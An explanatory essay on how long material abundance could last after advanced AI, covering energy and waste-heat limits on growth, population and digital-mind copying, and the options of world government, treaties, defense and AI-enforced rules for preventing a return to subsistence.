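Imas worries about the political effects of a basic income, because people who can't earn a living would depend on elected officials for their basic needs. He sees shares as safer because people would own them, but they would take years to pay out much. He also likes that a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings and taxes them as they earn more, could start as soon as it became law, although a later government could cancel it. Trammell and Ho imagine going further than shares by giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines, as workers can now shut down a factory by striking. They concede that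 this could be very dangerous if done badly.

In July 2026, Jacobs and Imas's *Economic Policy for AGI* assessed eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up in different scenarios. Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, examined 24 measures and recommended introducing them in phases, with a negative income tax as the main policy and targeted industrial policy supporting it. This kind of plan suits the present uncertainty because a negative income tax costs little if most people keep their jobs and expands automatically if they lose them. However, it would not prevent ownership from concentrating.

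AI companies have offered similar proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but acknowledges uncertainty about the right answers. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers from above can't work, because the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a new social contract. If so, people would do best to secure their share while employers and governments still need them.

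Redistribution could also bring back the population problem. Trammell and Patel point out that when income comes from inherited capital, parents with many children leave less to each, so wealth eventually concentrates among those who save the most. If a government instead guaranteed every person a similar share of output, groups with the highest birth rates would receive a growing part of it.

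## How long could a period of abundance last?

An economy of self-reproducing machines might grow faster than population, copying and wants combined for a while, but not forever, because even the galaxy holds a finite amount of energy and matter. How long abundance lasts therefore depends on when output stops growing and how fast claimants multiply after that.

### Growth and the supply of sunlight

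Energy gives the clearest limit, because every physical process needs some. In 2022 people used about 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average rate of about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, the time it takes to reach some multiple of today's level is

years = ln(multiple) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.3 percent a year, energy use would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 380 years. At 30 percent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it would take about 33 years. The Sun's whole output is some 19 trillion times present use, and growth would reach that in about 1,340 years at the slower rate and 117 at the faster.

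In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the average of the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. He had earlier calculated on his blog, Do the Math, how long solar power could sustain that growth, starting from 12 terawatts. Solar panels of 20 percent efficiency on all land would supply 7,000 terawatts, enough for 275 years of growth. Perfectly efficient panels would add 70 years, covering the oceans would add 55, and catching the 30 percent of sunlight that the Earth reflects would add 16. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, the fivefold gain from perfect panels would last six years instead of 70.

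Murphy doesn't expect anyone to get that far. He thinks energy use will probably peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down, and then decline. His own figures make this look too gloomy. Solar panels on 1 percent of the land would supply about 70 terawatts, more than three times what the world uses now.

### Waste heat

Long before people ran out of energy, they would have trouble getting rid of it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drove a car or a computer. Spread over the whole planet, this heat now amounts to 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what happens if it keeps growing. For energy from nuclear or fossil fuels, their model comes down to

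temperature = 288 × (1 + heat / 238)^(1/4)

Temperatures are in kelvins, and 288 is the Earth's present average (15 °C). Heat is in watts per square meter, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The formula uses a fourth root because a warmer surface radiates much more heat into space.

Balbi and Lingam estimate that about 20 watts of waste heat per square meter, some 500 times today's level, would warm the Earth by 6 degrees. An earlier modeling study found that this might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. About 170 watts would cause warming of 42 degrees, at which a planet like the Earth might start to lose its water. They conclude that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, the planet will stop being habitable within roughly a thousand years.

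The model is crude. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100, and the model gave 0.36 degrees of warming where the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. But a crude estimate is good enough here because growth is exponential. Getting the heat wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by a century at 2.3 percent growth and by about nine years at 30 percent.

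Solar power would reduce this heating but not prevent it. Sunlight warms the Earth anyway, so panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. In this model, even perfect panels add about 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they produce. Using them delays the danger marks by about 50 years at 2.3 percent growth and by less than five years at 30 percent.

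The table shows when energy use would reach each limit. The last column assumes energy use doubles every year, roughly the pace Binder calculates for an industry that can reproduce itself.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | At 2.3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of 20% efficiency on all land | 350 | 260 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 degrees | 500 | 270 years | 24 years | 9 years |
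| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 380 years | 33 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,340 years | 117 years | 44 years |

An industrial explosion confined to Earth could run at full speed for only about a decade. Balbi and Lingam mention ways around the heat limit, such as shading the planet from some sunlight or moving industry into space. Either would let growth continue for longer, as would better efficiency.

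Abundance could continue after growth ends. At the 6-degree limit, 8.2 billion people sharing the energy equally would each have 500 times as much as the average person uses today. If the population and its wants then stayed the same, people could keep living that way for as long as their energy source lasted.

### Could output keep growing without more energy?

Economic output can grow faster than energy use. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year, and Murphy attributes about 2 points of this to growing energy use and 1 point to getting more value from each unit of energy. Part of that 1 point comes from more efficient machines, which are approaching their limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion. LEDs are ten times as efficient as old light bulbs and could improve only about threefold more.

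After that, growth would have to come from things that need little energy, such as counseling or art. Murphy imagines an economy in which energy use has stopped growing and half of all spending goes to physical goods. If total output keeps growing tenfold every century, physical goods fall to 5 percent of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5 percent after two hundred. Murphy finds this absurd because food and energy would become almost free, so one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

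Murphy's argument holds for scarce essentials, since their owners could charge more as everyone else got richer. It has little bearing on essentials that people already have as much of as they want. Spending on light in Britain fell to 0.2 percent of income, and nobody cornered the market. Anyone who tried to buy all the food would also drive up the price with every purchase.

A more general version of the argument compares economic growth with the number of atoms in the galaxy. In *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that income doubles only once a century, or grows about 0.7 percent a year. After a million years, income would have grown by a factor of 10^3000, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. At that rate, there would be one present-day world economy for every atom after about 23,000 years.

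Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing at the familiar rate of 2 percent a year, in 8,200 years it would need several economies the size of today's for every atom in our galaxy. That is less time than people have been farming. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20 years.

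One reply is that a fixed amount of matter may not put a fixed limit on value, because people could keep finding better ways to arrange it. In an online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a reader noted that Jeff Bezos has 78 organs and about $200 billion, or some $3 billion per organ. That ratio isn't evidence of how rich he can get, and by the same reasoning, output per atom isn't evidence of how large the economy can get.

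In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky tests how long growth could last under very generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of anyone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that a "perfect year" is made up entirely of such seconds. He then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach even this level in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each perfect year to be about 20 billion times better.

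Karnofsky admits that this is no proof. But if some arrangement of matter is that valuable, he thinks people would probably discover the principle behind it, rebuild everything accordingly, and get close to the maximum quickly, rather than through steady growth of 2 percent for ten thousand years. Hanson also hedges, saying in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* that the growth seems impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies".

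Counting information instead of atoms changes the date only a little. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. A participant in the same discussion put this at about 10^75 bits for the Earth and 4 × 10^106 for the galaxy. If the economy needs at least one more bit for each unit of growth, growth of 2 percent a year would reach the Earth's limit in about 8,700 years and the galaxy's in about 12,400.

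Faster progress would reach its limits sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach its ultimate physical limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilization could keep up that pace for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

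The computer scientist Nick Szabo, on his blog Unenumerated, suggested storing information in particles of light rather than in atoms. If engineers could turn the Sun's matter into light, which may be impossible, the light could hold about 10^97 bits, compared with about 10^57 atoms in the solar system. Szabo wrote that the method would only delay the limit. If storage per atom rose 10^40-fold, growth of 2 percent a year would use up the gain in about 4,700 years.

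A serious objection remains. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2009 that even if a region of space allows only finitely many arrangements of matter, nobody knows how valuable the best one is. A commenter on the online post *The Upper Limit of Value* argued that known physics could be wrong in a way that permits infinite value, and put the chance above 0.1 percent. A chance that small could matter to someone comparing infinite stakes, but it is a poor reason to expect growth to continue.

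The argument about value per atom matters less for abundance than it seems to. Endless improvement in what people can do with the same matter could satisfy growing wants, but it could not support an endlessly growing population, because each member needs some matter and energy to exist.

### Settling other stars

Space is enormous, so settling it would raise the ceiling on output enormously. But it would not allow exponential growth for long. Suppose settlers spread outward from the Earth in all directions at a constant speed. After t years they have reached a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, and whose volume is proportional to t³. The growth rate of that volume is

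growth of territory = 3 / t

which is 3 percent a year after a century, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years, and 0.03 percent after 10,000. The speed of the settlers affects how much territory they have but not how fast it grows in percentage terms. Ships at a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth of the volume that light-speed ships would, and the territory would still grow by 3/t.

If the population grows by 1 percent a year the whole time, the territory grows faster than the population from year 100 to year 300, and territory per person rises to 3.7 times its level in year 100. After that, the population grows faster. By about year 670 each person has only as much territory as in year 100, and by year 2,000 each has about 1/22,000 of that amount.

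Real expansion would be slower and less even. The galaxy is a flat disk, so once settlers had spread through its full thickness, their territory would grow more like t² than t³. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, estimate that reaching the far side of the galaxy would take at least 60,000 years, and that Andromeda, the next large galaxy, is about two million light-years away. Growth would be rapid while people settled the Milky Way, then nearly stop for a very long time.

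Sandberg and Manheim also estimate how much economic growth the galaxy could support under increasingly generous assumptions. If people turned its entire mass into plutonium worth $5.24 a milligram, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.075 percent a year over 100,000 years. If the mass were instead turned into 4 × 10^40 people, each producing as much every year as the whole world does now, the return would be 0.1 percent. Even if each person produced a googol (10^100) dollars a year, it would be only 0.3 percent.

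Population growth would reach the same limit. At 1 percent a year, today's 8.2 billion people would become 4 × 10^40 in about 7,100 years, long before anyone could reach most of the galaxy. The solar system would fill up much sooner. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, but a population growing by 1 percent a year would multiply by three billion in about 2,200 years. At 3 percent, it would take about 740 years.

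### How fast claimants would use up a surplus

Once output has stopped growing, or slowed to a crawl, a simple formula gives the time until everyone is back at subsistence. Let k be output per head as a multiple of subsistence, and let n be the rate at which claimants outgrow output. Output per head then shrinks by n a year, and it reaches subsistence when k × e^(−n × t) = 1, so that

t = ln(k) / n

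If output per head is a hundred times subsistence and the number of claimants grows 1 percent a year faster than output, the surplus lasts about 460 years. The table shows other cases.

| Output per head, as a multiple of subsistence | Claimants outgrow output by 1% a year | By 3% a year | Copies double every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 years | 77 years | 3.3 months |
| 100 | 460 years | 154 years | 6.6 months |
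| 10,000 | 920 years | 307 years | 13 months |

How long a surplus lasts depends on the logarithm of initial output per head, so being richer extends it relatively little. A society that starts at 10,000 times subsistence keeps its surplus only twice as long as one that starts at 100 times subsistence.

The surplus runs out at the end of these periods, but abundance would end earlier. If people want ten times what they need to survive, a society at a hundred times subsistence starts with ten times what everyone wants. If average income then falls 1 percent a year, it drops below what people want after about 230 years and reaches subsistence about 230 years after that. Someone who starts with a tenth of the average income, and whose income falls at the same rate, reaches subsistence about 230 years before the average does.

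The last column applies only if there are enough computers to run copies that double every month. A factory that takes a year to build its own equivalent cannot supply computers that fast. While industry and copies both double every year, n is zero and output per copy doesn't fall. Fast copying uses up a surplus quickly only if the surplus can be converted into computers and power for more minds. In a society at a hundred times subsistence, keeping everyone alive takes 1 percent of output, and the other 99 percent provides comfort. If people or machines could convert all of that 99 percent within months, the surplus could be gone in under seven months. If each doubling took a year, it would last nearly seven years.

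Falling costs can offset part of the growth in numbers. In Hanson's model of machine workers, output per worker and the cost of running a worker both halve about every two years, so k stays the same. This can continue only while computers keep getting cheaper, and Lloyd's limit implies that they cannot do so indefinitely.

Abundance could end even if only a small minority multiplies. Suppose output is fixed at a hundred times what the present population needs, and 99 percent of people keep their numbers constant while the other 1 percent grow by 3 percent a year. The surplus lasts about 307 years, twice as long as if the whole population grew that fast. In a society of ten billion people at a hundred times subsistence, a lineage like Schwitzgebel's that began with one digital mind and doubled every year would use up all of the output after about 40 years if its copies could earn or seize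 it.

The formula also assumes a smooth decline, but the decline might not be smooth. Murphy revisits *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer models of population, industry, food and pollution mostly ended in collapse before 2100. This was mainly because people live for decades, so a population keeps growing and using resources well after the damage has begun. Murphy argues that it is too early to accept critics' common claim that history has refuted the report, since the runs that end in collapse look much like the real world so far. Even if those models are wrong, a population with long lives could overshoot the level that output can support and then fall below subsistence before it recovered.

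### Hanson's dream time

Hanson thinks humanity is already in such a passing period. He calls it the dream time, after the Aboriginal Australian belief that what happens in the "dreamtime" sets the values and laws of society. In his view, our distant ancestors and distant descendants have more in common with each other than with us. Our ancestors lived near subsistence in small, scattered groups where little changed. He expects our descendants to live near subsistence too, scattered across space, with most of what is worth discovering already known. In the short period between them, output has grown faster than population.

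Hanson calls this period a dream because wealth lets people hold beliefs and habits that don't help them survive or reproduce. A poor farmer who misjudged the weather might starve, but a rich person can be wrong about a great deal and still live long and comfortably. His examples include spending vast sums on medicine that doesn't improve health and having far fewer children than people could afford. He expects our descendants to be "basically happy". He also thinks that a few decisions made in this period, such as those about nuclear weapons or rampaging robots, could permanently change the options open to them.

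Hanson gives no end date, but his figures can be used to make a rough estimate. He has put average income today at about twenty times subsistence. If output stopped growing now and the number of claimants grew by 1 percent a year, the dream time would end in about 300 years. If output kept growing for a while first, the dream time would last longer. But Hanson also predicted, from the pattern of earlier jumps in growth, that a new era would begin within about seventy years, in which the economy would double every week or two. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that the economy would then reach its limits within a century or two. Since fast growth began only about two centuries ago, the whole dream time might last no more than 500 years, unless people stop multiplying.

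Hanson made an exception for strong central controls. But a reader of the essay thought some kind of limit was likely, because people in power would probably restrict reproduction as soon as it caused them trouble. Fifteen years later, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful it might be for people to go back to habits that help them survive.

The next era in Hanson's forecast, that of the emulated workers he calls ems, would be far shorter. Hanson's *The Age of Em* puts its length at a year or two, with the economy doubling in less than a month. He extrapolates from past eras, each of which was much shorter than the one before and had much faster growth. According to Overcoming Bias' *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, people lived by foraging for about two million years and by farming for seven to ten thousand, and the industrial era has lasted 160 to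 240 years so far. Hanson calls such inferences crude, since he has only three eras to go on.

If an economy's energy use doubled every month, it would rise from 20 terawatts to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 13 months, and to the Sun's whole output in about three years and eight months. So an economy could not keep doubling every month for much longer than Hanson supposes, although ems could extend the period somewhat by using energy more efficiently.

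An em (a computer emulation of a human brain) that ran a thousand times as fast as a human would live through a thousand years or more in one or two calendar years. Most ems would not enjoy abundance, since they would earn barely enough to pay for their computers. The humans who owned the capital would be rich, but they could be sure of staying rich for only a year or two. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in its *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that something else might happen after that, "I know not what."

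### Scenarios

Suppose income starts at twenty times subsistence, as in Hanson's estimate, and output rises in proportion to energy use, which grows by 30 percent a year until it reaches a limit. If that limit is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the population grows by 1 percent a year, output stops growing after 33 years, at about 88,000 times subsistence per head. Population growth then takes another 1,140 years to bring output per head back down to subsistence.

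All the durations in the table are times until the average person is back at subsistence, assuming no disasters. Karnofsky notes that growth could also end in a collapse, for instance through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the chance of a collapse were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one within 460 years would be 37 percent.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | How long the surplus lasts |
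|---|---|---|
| Numbers stop growing | Fertility stays at or below replacement, and nobody copies minds that need a share | No fixed end |
| Growth to the Sun's whole output | Output grows 30% a year, population 1% | About 3,400 years |
| Growth to the sunlight the Earth absorbs | Output grows 30% a year, population 1% | About 1,200 years |
| The same with faster population growth | Output grows 30% a year, population 3% | About 400 years |
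| Large families in one group | Output fixed at 100 times subsistence; 1% of people grow 3% a year | About 310 years |
| Large families everywhere | Output fixed at 100 times subsistence; population grows 3% a year | About 150 years |
| One copying lineage | Output fixed at 100 times subsistence for 10 billion people; copies double every year and can obtain resources | About 40 years |
| Mass copying | Output fixed at 100 times subsistence; copies double every month and the hardware exists | Under 7 months |

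The most important assumption is how fast the number of claimants grows after output stops growing. Raising the ceiling on output three-billionfold, from the sunlight that reaches the Earth to all the energy the Sun gives off, makes the surplus last about three times as long. Slowing population growth from 3 percent to 1 percent has almost the same effect, and with no population growth the surplus lasts indefinitely.

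## What could make abundance permanent?

A small minority could end abundance. A group with very large families, a lineage of minds that copy themselves, or a few owners with unlimited wants might eventually take most of what everyone else would like to keep. So abundance will not become permanent just because most people prefer it. It can be permanent only if someone can stop the exceptions or something makes them harmless.

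### When can people choose their future?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so when the two fought over territory, the farmers usually had more people and won. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake because nobody chose it.

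He presents the ways to avoid such a future in a flowchart with three questions. Will there be a world government? If not, will separate powers coordinate strongly enough to restrain one another? If they don't, will defense be so much easier than attack that each power can ignore the others? If every answer is no, competition determines the future. If any answer is yes, people have a chance to choose their future, though they may still choose badly or not at all.

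The most important choice for abundance is a limit on population. A country might keep its population small so that everyone can live well, but the limit will not last if a neighbor can outgrow the country and take its land.

### A world government

A world government would be the most obvious kind of singleton. Because it could use force against anyone who broke its rules, it could ban extra copying without putting law-abiding people at a disadvantage.

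Past trends don't settle whether a world government will form. Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing international bodies might gradually gain power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear energy from a country that it thinks is building weapons, but it can't use force. The United States is a partial precedent, since its states peacefully replaced their loose confederation with a federal government in the 1780s.

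The other path is conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent before the Industrial Revolution to about 15 percent after it, and Britain became a leading power. The United States and China each have roughly 15 percent today. If one of them began to double its output every year, as in Binder's industrial explosion, while other economies did not grow, its share would reach 95 percent in about seven years. Weapons could still protect the other countries. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make attacking it very dangerous.

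A world government would also have to last. If the chance of its collapse were 0.1 percent a year, it would have even odds of surviving about 700 years. The yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for it to have even odds of surviving a million years. Assadi notes that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will support life. Hanson has suggested that a world government might "rot", as firms and legal systems seem to, because it would have no competitors forcing it to work well.

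Distance would also weaken a government's ability to enforce limits on reproduction. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so people on Earth would learn of a violation there about four years late. If police ships flew at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive about 46 years after the violation. A lineage of minds that doubled every year would have run out of local resources long before then. The government would have to send its enforcers along with the first settlers.

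### Agreement among separate powers

Groups can sometimes keep shared rules without a central authority to enforce them. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, studied many such cases, including the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licenses, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot over every day. Anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the system themselves. Countries have also had some success in keeping shared rules, notably in limiting the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

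A limit on copying minds would be harder to keep than a limit on fishing, because a cheat could make the copies secretly in a data center and gain much more than a few extra fish. Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational rivals fail to agree. They may know things about their own strength that they can't safely reveal, and they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. For example, two countries might agree that the stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and could avoid fighting by giving it 60 percent of the disputed land. But the stronger country could then use its new land to demand more.

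Technology might help treaties last. Countries could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty, or rivals could jointly build robots to enforce one. AI systems might show each other their code to prove they would keep a promise. Assadi doubts that this would be easy, partly because present AI systems can't read their own workings much better than people can read their brains. Cheating can also be very hard to spot in ordinary software. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write honest-looking software that secretly cheated on inspections for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

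Abundance itself might make agreement easier, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued. Suppose a ruler controls half of the world's output and could fight for the rest, at the risk of falling to subsistence. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to the ruler's wellbeing, victory is worth one doubling. A ruler at ten times subsistence would lose about 3.3 doublings in defeat, so war would make sense only with at least a 77 percent chance of winning. A ruler at a thousand times subsistence would lose about ten doublings and would need a 91 percent chance. But this assumes that extra wealth adds less to rulers' wellbeing as they get richer, as it does for most people, and that might not be true of digital minds.

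The number of parties is another weakness. If 190 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping a copying limit, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 15 percent. The others would need some way to stop any country that broke the limit.

### A strong advantage for defenders

If nobody could conquer anybody else, a community could limit its population and ignore what its neighbors did. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach them, so the sea protected a way of life that farming had replaced almost everywhere else.

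*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a 2009 list by the computer engineer Wei Dai, includes the same idea under the name "strong security." Dai compiled the list in response to Hanson, who replied that security might keep incomes high in the countries that limited their populations but would not raise the median for the world. Suppose the world has two countries of ten million people, both safe from attack, and one grows to 990 million and falls to subsistence. The other keeps its abundance but has only 1 percent of the world's people. A reader answered that security could be enough if something else led most countries to adopt population limits. Without security, every country would have to agree to them.

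Another reader doubted that rich countries would only defend themselves. Hanson's forecast implies a roughly tenfold fall in living standards, far worse than the Great Depression, which helped bring about the Second World War. Countries that limited their own populations might force their neighbors to do the same, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

Defense also doesn't stop a group within the borders from growing quickly, and it has to stay ahead of every new weapon, as the Andamanese found when better ships reached them. Space might eventually offer safer borders, because its expansion will put distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years.

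### The chance that all three fail

Assadi turns the flowchart into a formula for the lowest probability that a consistent person can give to an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither)

The table works this out for three invented sets of opinions.

| | Doubtful | Undecided | Hopeful |
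|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a world government | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of strong coordination, if there is no world government | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a strong defensive advantage, if there is neither | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Lowest chance of an evolutionary future | 58% | 29% | 5% |

Even the hopeful person has to accept a 5 percent chance. Getting below 1 percent would require giving each condition a chance of almost 80 percent, or being nearly certain of one of them. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger, and he doesn't defend any particular numbers.

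The probabilities are conditional, and estimates that ignore this are too low. Distrust that prevented a world government would probably prevent strong treaties too. If the undecided person lowered the chance of coordination from 30 to 10 percent for that reason, the result would rise from 29 to 38 percent.

The result is a lower bound because a condition can hold and still not have its intended effect. If the undecided person's world government failed to limit competition half the time, the total would rise 20 points to 49 percent. Assadi also says to reduce the figure to account for the chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first. A 20 percent chance of that would lower 29 percent to about 24.

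The formula assumes that competition always wins if nothing stops it, which is uncertain for population. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi calls it an open question whether selection will raise human fertility again, and recommends the paper by Arenberg and colleagues that shows why it might not. He worries more about digital minds, because their numbers could increase without a broad consensus.

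### Routes that need no enforcement

Dai made the six-item list to make people less sure of Hanson's conclusion. Dai wrote that people should list every way an outcome could fail, and ask whether all of them are really unlikely, before calling it inevitable. If six routes were independent and each had a 20 percent chance of working, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one worked. Hanson replied that he was giving his best estimates and didn't claim to be 99.9 percent confident.

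A world government and strong security are two of the six things that could make abundance permanent. Unlimited growth is another, but known physics seems to rule it out. One reader hoped that people could keep moving into newly created universes. Hanson pointed out that being able to create a universe wouldn't necessarily let us move 10^70 creatures into it.

Dai also suggested that competition between countries might limit population. A country that spent too much on raising people and too little on machines would lose power to its rivals, so the surviving countries would have few people and a lot of capital. Dai thought this was why China had adopted its one-child policy. Hanson told Dai to learn more growth theory but didn't say exactly what was wrong with the argument. Full automation strengthens the argument, because an extra person would then add almost nothing to a country's power.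 But making existing people comfortable would add nothing either, so a government at risk of conquest would have as much reason to cut consumption as to cut births. Competition might therefore keep the population small without keeping it rich.

Ideas might also keep birth rates low. Dai imagined ideas and habits that spread by diverting people's time from raising children, as careers and entertainment may do now. Hanson asked why having children couldn't be an equally good way to spread ideas, since parents pass ideas on to them. Dai replied that a new distraction could appear at any moment and reduce population growth again.

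Readers then argued over whether any distraction would work on everyone. One pointed to the Amish, most of whose children stay in the community even though they see something of modern life. Each generation loses the members most attracted to that life, so those who remain may be growing more resistant to it. Dai wondered whether rich altruists could invent new distractions faster than people adapted. Szabo wrote on Unenumerated that culture might keep ahead of genes, but that computerized minds might reproduce and evolve as fast as culture does. That seems the greatest weakness of this route, since it might work for humans for a very long time but fail for digital minds within a few years.

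The last route on Dai's list is regular disaster. If the population grew 1 percent a year, a plague or war that killed half of it every 70 years would keep it from growing in the long run. The survivors might live well, as English workers did after the Black Death, though wars would also destroy machines. Calling this abundance would be odd, since half the population would die in each disaster.

### What the rules would say

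In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom accepts that lasting abundance needs rules. According to Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Bostrom expects that if everyone could live in luxury, the population would grow until the luxury was gone. Because land is finite, he argues, population control has to apply across national borders. He adds that some coordination may have to happen before technological progress "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them".

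Bostrom does not explain how to make abundance permanent. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor jokes that readers must wait for his next book for the answer, and complains that they can't tell how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. Bostrom left the explanation out deliberately. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* that the book "just brackets" the problems of controlling AI and governing its use so that he could ask what people would do once they had solved them. But population differs from those problems because a solution to it would have to keep working forever.

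The simplest rule is a direct limit on births or copies. To protect abundance, it would have to keep the number of claimants from growing faster than output, after allowing for growth in what each one wants. The limit might allow fast population growth during early space settlement, but it would have to tighten as the percentage growth rate of the settlers' territory fell.

Governments can enforce limits on human births only by interfering in people's private decisions, and they can be wrong that limits are needed. Assadi says the mistaken belief that the modern world is Malthusian did great harm through policies such as China's birth limits. Readers of Dai's list suggested gentler methods, such as taxes or contraception that works until someone switches it off. Others replied that, under these methods, the people most determined to have children would have more of them than everyone else.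 A gentle method might therefore work for a few generations and then need strengthening.

Copying would be easier to limit in one way, since every copy needs a computer and electricity, so an authority could inspect data centers without examining any minds. But a cap on electricity would not cap the number of minds. If the energy needed to run one halved every two years, the same supply could run 32 times as many after ten years.

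Another possible rule would require anyone who creates a mind to give it enough capital to live on permanently. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an income of $100,000 requires an endowment of $2 million. The rule would limit the number of minds without a quota. If the world's capital earned $10,000 trillion a year, not quite a hundred times today's total output, it could endow at most 100 billion minds. After that, nobody could create another until someone died or output grew. In effect, the rule would force every family to follow Caplan's strategy of few children and large inheritances.

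Suppose a rule required every new mind to be endowed with capital. A mind that could sell its endowment might spend the money and then compete for wages, so a trust would have to hold the capital and pay out only the income. If returns fell to 1 percent when growth ended, $2 million would bring in only $20,000 a year, so a fixed share of land and energy would be safer. The rule would also let the rich have many children and the poor none, unless everyone started with enough capital to endow a child. It would fail if one country let people create minds with nothing.

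The question of ownership is sharpest in space, because whoever arrives somewhere first may be able to hold it. Assadi fears that settlers who want only to spread would outpace those who stop to enjoy what they have. He suggests that a world government could assign property rights and take land back from owners who don't pay their taxes. Separate powers could instead agree on how to divide space and which digital minds people may create.

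Equal shares would be enormous at first. If today's 8.2 billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have more than 2,000 times the energy that the whole world now uses. People are more likely to agree to equal shares while nobody knows who will win the race, and an agreement signed after one country had taken the best sites would achieve much less. Shares would also need an inheritance rule, because a family that doubled in size every generation would cut each member's share to about a thousandth after ten generations.

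### AI systems that keep the rules

Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die, and their successors often disagree with them. Advanced AI might remove this source of change. Assadi gives several reasons, drawing on a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about AI and lock-in, in which an institution or set of values becomes practically impossible to change. AI systems need not age, they can keep exact copies of their goals, and they could be reset if those goals drifted. They could also interpret a rule intelligently in situations its authors never imagined, which a written constitution can't do by itself.

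Keeping several copies of a rule could make losing it very unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in any year, and every year the system restores all copies to the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance of losing the rule is about one in 3,400 a year. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently. A hacker, or a flaw present from the start, could affect all of them at once.

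The harder problem is giving the AI systems the right goals in the first place, since researchers' methods for doing so are still imperfect. A reader of Dai's list compared society to the human body, where healthy cells stop dividing when other cells signal them to, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't. These controls sustain the body's abundance, though they sometimes fail and people die of cancer. The reader thought that a society could also contain runaway growth for as long as it added controls faster than new ways around them appeared.

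Controls that can last a million years can also keep a bad government in power that long. Caplan has argued that a worldwide totalitarian state might be especially stable because its rulers would see no better society elsewhere and it could "economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". AI would strengthen such a state by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. If leaders stopped aging, people could no longer count on a tyrant dying of old age.

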